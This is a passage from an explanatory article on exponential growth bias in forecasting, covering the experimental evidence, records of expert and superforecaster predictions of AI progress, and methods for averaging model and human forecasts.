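A second error, exponential growth bias, appears when the chart has a linear axis. Suppose a series runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A person who repeats the last step of 8 five more times forecasts 56, while the doubling series reaches 512. If the person also damps the slope by 13%, the forecast falls to about 51. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from treating the curve as a line. To separate the two errors, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people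 extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. Participants' forecasts were precise and largely unbiased for the linear trends but too low for the exponential ones.

Exponential growth bias occurs even when people aren't looking at a graph. The economists Stango and Zinman, who linked it to households' financial decisions in 2009, defined it as a tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, applies their definition to epidemics. For example, a deposit of $1,000 at 7% interest earns $70 in the first year. A saver who assumes it will earn $70 every year expects to have $3,800 after 40 years, but with compound interest the account holds about $15,000. In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly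 over 40 years.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, March 17 to 21. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so people understated the exponential growth over the period by 45.7%. Because they were estimating past cases, a sensible expectation that growth would soon slow can't explain the error.

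### Doubling times and dates

One remedy is to describe the growth differently. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The students then had to estimate, without a calculator, either the number of cases in 30 days or the time until the country reached a million cases.

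| Question and description of growth | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in 30 days, at 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Cases in 30 days, doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |
| Days to a million, at 26% a day | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Days to a million, doubling every 3 days | 30 | 30 | 21% |

A doubling time makes the mental arithmetic easier. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days, which is roughly a thousandfold increase. The median answer was still only a quarter of the true number. When cases doubled every eight days, the median answer was 15,000, slightly above the correct 13,105.

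Asking for a date worked even better, but part of the improvement comes from the change of units. When cases double every three days, a date that is three days late is equivalent to a case count that is wrong by a factor of two, though it sounds like a smaller mistake. To use this remedy for technology, a forecaster could ask an engineer when battery packs will pass a given price, then convert the answer into a price for the year of interest and check whether it still looks reasonable.

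The students also estimated how many infections a country would avoid over 30 days by slowing the spread from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median estimate was 8,600. When the growth rates were given as doubling times, the median rose to 82,000, still less than a tenth of the correct answer. Comparing two growth rates was harder than projecting one, and a planner has to make the same kind of comparison between fast and slow scenarios for a technology.

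### Logarithmic axes

People extend straight lines fairly well, which is a reason to show them exponential growth on a logarithmic axis. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) briefly explained logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, then showed them the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic and ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

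With logarithmic axes, forecasts were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and the axis range made no difference. The worst forecasts came from linear axes that ran to 10,000, which make the early growth look almost flat. But for the three fastest epidemics, logarithmic charts were generally no better than linear charts that ended at 1,000. A linear axis that fits the data can therefore provide some of the benefit attributed to a logarithmic one.

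Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), however, found in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* that people who saw Covid deaths charted on a logarithmic scale understood the past course of the pandemic less well and made less accurate predictions than people who saw a linear scale. The explanation that Hutzler and colleagues gave their volunteers may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

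*Is my visualization better than yours?* helps reconcile these results because it tested reading and prediction separately. With a linear axis, people gave correct answers about 90% of the time on the first three questions, which asked them to describe the graph. But about 40% of people then chose wrongly when they had to compare the curves and predict their future growth. A logarithmic axis helped with that prediction but made the graph harder to read, because people treated the small marks between the labeled values as evenly spaced. On a chart of AI time horizons, for example, the point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours represents about 3.2 hours, but a reader who assumes even spacing would read it as 5.5 hours.

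On another question, people underestimated growth on the linear scale and overestimated it on the logarithmic one. An analyst who switches to a logarithmic scale therefore can't assume that any remaining bias is toward forecasts that are too low. Printing the values beside the points would at least remove the need to estimate them from the graph.

### Tables, falling series and bar charts

Tables help a little. In the 1975 experiments, people forecast 400 when they saw numbers and 180 when they saw a graph, both far below the 22,026 that the series was heading for.

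Showing people a falling series instead of a rising one helped much more. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. This one is the rising index in reverse, so its correct value after five more years is 3. Among students who forecast a value, the best quarter were about right, and the median student took account of 54% to 65% of the exponent, compared with about 20% for rising numbers. Students who were asked when the series would fall to a given level did better still, and three quarters of their answers were no more than about two years late. Many technology series can be inverted in this way. For example, a forecaster can ask how much a given amount of computing costs instead of how much computing a dollar buys.

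The gain from using a falling series is smaller on a graph. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment. One curve in each pair started slowly and sped up, like ordinary exponential growth. The other started fast and leveled off, like the falling number series. In 67% of the choices, students picked the curve that leveled off as the one that would get there first, so they still underestimated how fast the accelerating curve would get there. In half of the charts, the curve that leveled off was the rising one, and the results were nearly the same. The benefit on a graph therefore seems to come from seeing the steep part of the curve early, whether it rises or falls. Falling graphs also make small values hard to distinguish. On a linear axis that starts at 22,026, 148 and 3 are practically at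 the same height, so a reader cannot tell a poor forecast from a perfect one.

ScienceAlert reported that UK researchers showed more than 4,000 people graphs of a fictitious company's past sales, and that people made consistently lower forecasts from bar charts than from other formats. A team that collects forecasts from several experts should therefore show them all the same type of chart, or some of their disagreement will come from the format.

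### Warnings and step-by-step forecasts

Telling people about the bias has had mixed results. Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. This made their estimates of past cases curve upward more, but only partly corrected them. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about exponential growth bias still drastically underestimated the growth.

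Breaking the forecast into steps had a larger effect. In another experiment by Lammers and colleagues, participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast cases 15 days ahead. Those who had to write down a figure for every third day gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who went straight to the final figure. Forecasting in steps had no effect in 1975, probably because participants then had to work out the growth rate themselves. In the Lammers experiment, each step matched the stated doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous figure.

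People may not ask for help with growth calculations when they need it. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) let participants pay for help with the arithmetic in growth problems. The amount participants were willing to pay had little to do with how much the help would have improved their answers. A forecasting team would do better to build the arithmetic steps into its forecasting form than to make them optional.

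Step-by-step doubling can also encourage naive extrapolation. The number of cases grows 32-fold in 15 days if it keeps doubling every three days. If the doubling time lengthens to eight days at the start of the period, as in Schonger and Sele's example of a country that takes protective measures, cases grow less than fourfold. The form should therefore include a question about how long the current doubling time will last, and why, before the doubling steps.

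## Checking whether judgment or extrapolation has done better on technology questions

To decide how much weight to give a person or a model, a forecaster needs cases in which both forecast the same real technology and someone later checked the results. Energy costs provide some. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took six energy technologies for which researchers had already collected experts' cost forecasts, and worked out what simple models would have forecast from earlier cost data. Some models extended the fall in cost over time, and others used Wright's law.

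Overall, the models predicted 2019 costs more accurately than the experts did. But almost every technology progressed faster than either had predicted. Meng and colleagues thought the likely reason was a change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. A model fitted to earlier years leaves out such a change, and the experts had underestimated it too.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

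The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, provides a broader record. From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, including questions on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

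Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

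| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad result alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

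On the climate questions, by contrast, forecasters expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

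Superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four AI results and closer on both climate questions. A tendency among superforecasters to expect less change would explain both patterns, as well as why the two groups were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

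However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat the trend forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. A no-change forecast is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been badly wrong about AI's mathematics scores. The institute's summary compares performance only across all subjects together, so the trend algorithm's good overall score does not show that it forecast the AI results better than people did. The summary describes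 the algorithm only as a simple extension of the current trend. Its performance on AI would have depended on the start date and scale, which also make a large difference to METR's trend.

### AI benchmarks with almost no history

Some AI benchmarks had hardly any past results to extrapolate from. MATH was a few months old in August 2021, when professional forecasters in a contest described in *AI forecasting one year in* predicted the best score for June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%. A trend model is unlikely to have done better with so little data.

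The surprising June 2022 result came out as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was starting, so its participants could have learned from it. They still gave low probabilities to the MATH score that AI later reached. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress, with actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH falling near the top of the ranges they had considered possible.

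In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, elifland (2022) asked for the best AI result on QuALITY's harder questions by January 1, 2025. The crowd of 36 forecasters overestimated the score, predicting 80.6 when the question resolved at 69.7. The tournament's participants had underestimated AI on the same benchmark, so the direction of the error can depend on the crowd and on the exact wording of the question.

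Forecasters did have past data on AI training spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates that the research group Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. Epoch AI assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. Over five years, spending would grow to between 4 and 26 times its starting level at Epoch AI's rates, but would less than double at the superforecasters' rates. Participants who forecast little growth argued that training costs had been stable for several years, that companies were cutting costs and that the recent increases could not last.

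These participants had considered whether the trend's causes would continue, but they gave great weight to the reasons for a slowdown. Their forecasts and Epoch AI's were very unlikely to both be right, but the comparison covers only each side's assumptions and doesn't include what companies later spent.

### The AI Digest's 2025 survey

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, an online publication, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed answers from 421 people. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The scores are percentages except on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts.

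| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was running. Some people answered before the organizers added o3's results, when the best scores were 55% on SWE-Bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath. The median forecast was more accurate on all five benchmarks than a forecast of no change, even when the no-change forecast used the later scores. The difference was small on SWE-Bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by 7.1 points and the no-change forecast by 9.2.

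Forecast errors near a benchmark's ceiling look smaller in percentage points than they are. The OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low and the SWE-Bench forecast was 7.1 points too high, but the two errors are about equal on the logit scale, because both forecasts missed the ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 1.75. The Cybench forecast put that ratio too low by a factor of 2.8, the largest error of the four. Among the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts, some ignored the existing trend and said only that the benchmark was hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

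Revenue was much harder to forecast than most of the benchmarks. The survey asked for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold.

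A trend forecast would have missed too. Many respondents said they had extended past growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected starting figure. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had done much the same, multiplying the survey's figure by what seemed a sensible rate to get $17 billion. She erred in the opposite direction on benchmarks, overestimating progress on all of them except FrontierMath.

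The no-change forecast was much more accurate than the median survey forecast on public concern. The survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The starting figure was about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2% and the result was 0.625%. People who expected AI to advance quickly seem to have assumed that public opinion would change quickly too.

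The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. With only three questions, this could easily be due to chance.

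Differences between the two exercises may explain why the AI Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks despite the misses in the 2022 tournament. The AI Digest asked about one year ahead instead of two or three, asked after two more years of rapid progress, and drew respondents who were unusually willing to expect large changes. Among those respondents, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

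### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly Forecasting Research Institute survey that collects AI forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. The fourth wave, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

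AI appeared to make five years of expected progress in a few weeks on a very small benchmark. A reader commented on the institute's post that the benchmark had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best four models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A 14% score is about two problems, so the median expert in effect forecast one more solved problem by the end of 2026 and three more by 2030. Each problem is worth almost 7 points. If the problems are treated as a random sample, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The reader also noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which made the jump to five less dramatic.

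Even so, the expert forecast was too low. The question counts the best score achieved, so it will resolve at 33% or higher regardless of scores on later problem sets. The panel disagreed widely about the longer run, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

Most of the other forecasts in the wave have not resolved yet. The median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or about 17% growth a year. People with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected that share to stay about the same until 2040.

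Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, has compared many of its forecasts with later events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. On FrontierMath, he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, again higher than most, but AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon were also too low.

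The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the set, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a result of this kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The solution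 came about 28 years before the researchers' median date, though one result cannot show that the panel's 60% was wrong.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had done better. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He estimated that an event they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

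### Trend forecasts written down in advance

Few people published a pure trend forecast of AI before the result was known. Todd came close in March 2025, when he listed what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now judges that about three of these forecasts were on track and three or four had progress happening too slowly. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he could not tell at the time whether the faster rate would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and AI stayed on the faster one.

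He also made a mistake similar to those people make with exponential curves in laboratory experiments. If a benchmark score had risen from 2% to 4% over some period, he tended to expect it to rise from 10% to 12% over another period of the same length, not from 10% to 20%. After he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, his forecasts became more accurate.

One of Cotra's forecasts can serve as a cleaner test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. When she wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She extended that rate and forecast 169 for the end of the year. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With some weeks of the year left, the rise she predicted was about three quarters of the actual rise, so her forecast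 was closer than a forecast of no change would have been.

Trend forecasts of AI have thus often been too low as well, though in these cases by less than the typical expert forecast. Meng and colleagues also found that trend forecasts of energy costs had smaller errors than expert forecasts. The carbon capture forecasts show that people can also expect far too much, so a forecaster cannot simply raise every human forecast to correct for caution.

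### Why a long list of misses can be weak evidence

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament were closely related, because the same advances in language models improved scores on all four tests. They are therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent results would be. If the results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500. If a single breakthrough was enough to produce all four, the chance could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities. That is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and a result with an 8.6% chance is surprising but not very rare.

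The same problem limits any accuracy score. Suppose a forecaster answers *n* questions and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho). The average error is then only as reliable as an average over

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and forty are worth just under 2. Adding more AI benchmarks from the same years therefore gives little new information about whether people or trends forecast AI better. Questions from other periods and other technologies would give more.

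Hindsight also makes it easy to pick a trend that forecast well. In early 2025, an analyst could have defended either the long-run trend in AI progress or the faster one since 2024. Someone who now compares human forecasts with the faster trend will find that extrapolation did clearly better, but only because that trend continued. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts avoid part of this problem because they apply the same rule to every technology.

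The timing of the scoring can also bias the record. The Olympiad question was in which year AI would win gold. If AI had fallen short in July 2025, the question would probably still be open and would not have counted among the 38. A question of this kind can resolve early only if progress is fast, so the first results will make forecasters look too cautious. Todd's comparison has the same weakness. In October 2026, a benchmark record could already show that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but no forecast of a record could be shown to be too high until the year ended. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies might still turn out to be too high.

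A team that keeps its own record can avoid these problems by writing down the trend forecast, its start date and its scale on the day a question opens. It should also give each question a fixed closing date and not score it until then, even if the answer seems obvious earlier.

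## Averaging the model forecast and the human forecast

In mechanical averaging, a team averages a trend forecast and a human forecast of the same quantity by a formula fixed in advance. The team has to choose the weights, but it doesn't have to decide case by case which forecast to believe. The best weights depend on how large each source's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

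### The error of a weighted average

Suppose the model gets a weight of *w* and the person gets the remaining 1 − *w*. If the model's error is *e*₁ and the person's is *e*₂, the error of the average is *we*₁ + (1 − *w*)*e*₂. Assume for now that neither source is biased, so both errors average out to zero over many forecasts. Squaring the combined error and taking the expected value gives its variance:

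*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, which measure the typical size of a miss, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Plotted against *w*, the variance is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at

best *w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Bates and Granger proposed this weighting in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of the research since then.

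Suppose a model has a typical error of 1.0, a person has a typical error of 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. With equal weights, the variance of the average's error is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.79, so its typical error is about 0.89. The best weight on the model is 1.08/1.72, or 0.63, which lowers the typical error to about 0.87. The average's typical error is 11% lower than the model's with equal weights and 13% lower with the best weights. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation.

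| Correlation | Error with equal weights | Best weight on the model | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.99 |

When the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the equal-weights average is worse than the model alone, and the best weight on the person is negative. If the model forecasts 10 and the person forecasts 12, the formula gives 9.4. At this correlation, both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and the person's tends to miss by more, so a human forecast above the model's suggests that both are too high. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that a weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.83 here.

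Since a low correlation helps so much, averaging a model's forecast with a person's should reduce error more than averaging two models' forecasts or two people's. Armstrong and Collopy found this when they reanalyzed forecasts of corporate earnings for 96 firms. Averaging statistical and human forecasts cut the percentage error by 5.2%, compared with 2.1% for averaging two statistical forecasts and 0.6% for averaging the forecasts of two groups of security analysts.

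### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, a team has to estimate the two standard deviations and the correlation from past forecasts, and weights based on these estimates often do worse than equal weights. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, a simple equal-weights combination came third on the yearly series.

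Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by treating the weight itself as uncertain. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, its uncertainty adds this amount to the variance of the combination:

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

In the example, the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1.72, and replacing equal weights with the best ones lowers the error variance by only 0.028. An estimated weight therefore does better than one half only if its standard deviation is below 0.13, the distance between the best weight, 0.63, and one half. A team that estimates the weight by regression would need about 30 past forecasts from each source for that precision. With yearly technology forecasts, that takes three decades, and neither the model nor the person can change in that time. Teams also usually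 estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts, which can bias the combination even when both forecasts are unbiased.

A team that does estimate weights can reduce the problem by ignoring the correlation, as *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) recommends. Each source's weight is then inversely proportional to its error variance. In the example, the model's weight would be 0.59 instead of 0.63, and the error would still round to 0.87.

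*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. Two combinations of the same forecasts share most of their error, because the uncertainty in the underlying models affects both. Their weights have to be far apart before their accuracy differs meaningfully. On this view, equal weights are not really better than estimated ones, and most comparisons cannot detect a difference between the two. Under either explanation, a team with a short record loses little by starting with a weight of one half on each source. Equal weights become a poor choice if one source is much worse than the other. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.3, equal weights beat the better source alone until the other source's typical error is about one and a half times as large.

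### Half model, half manager

In the best-known test of a half-and-half rule, Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations with both a simple statistical model and managers' forecasts. In all five, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone. The combination's *R*² was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better source, which implies that the better source explained roughly 56% of the variation in outcomes and the combination 65%. Blattberg and Hoch checked the result on data left out of the fit.

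The gain may look larger than it would be in practice, because *R*² measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. A manager whose forecasts are always 20% too high can still have an *R*² of 1. Armstrong and Collopy point out that the study did not estimate how much the combination reduced forecast errors. They also describe warehouse planners who knew their products well and forecast demand one day ahead. Averaging in a statistical forecast helped on series with low or medium variability, but the planners did better alone on the most variable series.

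Companies often combine the two sources more loosely. Fildes and Petropoulos found in 2015 that companies made 55.6% of their forecasts with a mix of statistics and judgment, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of theory and practice. *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) advises forecasters who have both a human and a statistical forecast to average them instead of using judgment to combine them. People who work from statistical forecasts tend to change reliable ones unnecessarily and ignore ones that would make an ideal baseline, according to the research summarized in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000).

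The field evidence that Armstrong and Collopy cite is consistent with Harvey's advice. US states that combined revenue forecasts by a formal procedure were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively. But the states chose their own procedures, so those with formal rules may have been better at forecasting for other reasons.

Averaging works badly when the person knows something decisive that the model doesn't include. Suppose a trend model forecasts that a factory will make 100,000 battery packs next year, but the production manager knows that the factory will close in January and forecasts zero. The average is 50,000 packs, which nobody expects. The manager should override the model because the two forecasts are not noisy estimates of the same thing. Harvey lists knowledge missing from the statistical forecast as one of the conditions that favor adjustment.

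### Correcting human bias before averaging

A person who is consistently too low pulls every average down. Paul Goodwin, who studies how to join judgment with statistical methods, has examined a remedy that uses the person's own record. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, and Goodwin (2000), in *Correct or combine?*, treat correction as a mechanical step, like averaging. In its standard form, the analyst fits a line to past outcomes and the person's past forecasts:

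outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast

An unbiased forecaster has an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 1. A positive *a* means the person's forecast is too low when they forecast zero, and a *b* above 1 means their forecasts vary too little. People who damp steep trends would tend to have a *b* above 1.

Suppose an engineer forecast growth in battery output of 20%, 30% and 40% in three past years, and the actual figures were 32%, 46% and 60%. The line through these points has an *a* of 4 and a *b* of 1.4. If the engineer now forecasts 25%, the corrected forecast is 4 + 1.4 × 25 = 39%. With a trend forecast of 45%, the average is 42%, compared with 35% without the correction. Real records fit a line much less closely, and both *a* and *b* have to be estimated from a short history. With only a handful of past forecasts, it is safer to leave *b* at 1 and add the average past error.

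The bias may also be deliberate. Goodwin argues that a "forecast" is a decision when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. A planner who fears empty shelves more than leftover stock has good reason to give a high number. A team should ask such a planner for the expected figure, average it with the model's forecast, and add the safety margin afterward.

A correction can also make forecasts worse when the bias differs between kinds of questions. In the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, Cotra's forecasts were too low for AI revenue and too high for most benchmarks, so a correction based on the revenue question would have made her benchmark forecasts worse.

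Forecasters can also correct the average itself. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* splits the error of a combined forecast into a part that was predictable when the forecast was made and a part that was not. Correcting the mean forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for the predictable part, with a coefficient of around 0.5, often made it materially more accurate.

### Crowds and epidemic models during COVID-19

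During the pandemic, researchers had many chances to combine human and model forecasts of a quantity that could grow exponentially. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which extends absolute error to forecasts given as ranges. The score is higher when the ranges are wide or the outcome falls outside them, so lower scores are better.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) covers forecasts collected over 21 weeks from October 2020. It compares a small crowd, usually about six people per question, with an ensemble of about five models from other research groups. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases and 26% worse for deaths. Case numbers depend on things that are hard to put in a model, such as new restrictions and changes in testing. Deaths follow cases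 after a delay that a model can calculate but people may struggle to judge.

Adding forecasts to the ensemble had similar effects. When Bosse and colleagues added the crowd's forecast and one of their own models, the ensemble's two-week score improved by 10% for cases but worsened by 1% for deaths. Its four-week score for deaths worsened by 5%.

A forecast can also be poor on its own and still improve an average. Another model by Bosse and colleagues calculated deaths from earlier cases, and its two-week-ahead forecasts scored 22% worse than the ensemble's. Adding it improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every forecast horizon, probably because it often erred in the opposite direction. This ensemble used the median of its members' forecasts. When Bosse and colleagues used the mean instead, adding the model had mixed effects, most of them slightly harmful.

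*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test in the United States from January to June 2021. It combined forecasts from 391 members of the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open with forecasts from 46 computational models. Individual people were slightly less accurate than individual models, but the combined human forecast was about as accurate as the combined model forecast. Adding the human forecasts to the model forecasts improved predictions of cases but not of deaths.

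The improvement depended partly on how McAndrew and colleagues handled missing answers. The average person had skipped 71% of the forecasts, compared with 34% for the average model. Of the several ways they tried to fill the gaps, using the median of the other forecasts produced the largest gain. The simplest version, which gave equal weight to only the sources that had answered everything, was about as accurate as the models alone. Equal weights and weights based on past accuracy gave similar results for cases, but for deaths the better choice depended on how the gaps were filled. The study included only six monthly surveys, all while the epidemic was generally declining, so these findings are tentative.

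### Averaging growth forecasts

For a fast-growing quantity, a team also has to choose which kind of average to use. If a trend model forecasts 16-fold growth and a person forecasts fourfold growth, the arithmetic mean is 10-fold and the geometric mean, the square root of 16 × 4, is eightfold. The geometric mean averages the number of doublings, since 16-fold growth is four doublings, fourfold is two, and eightfold is three.

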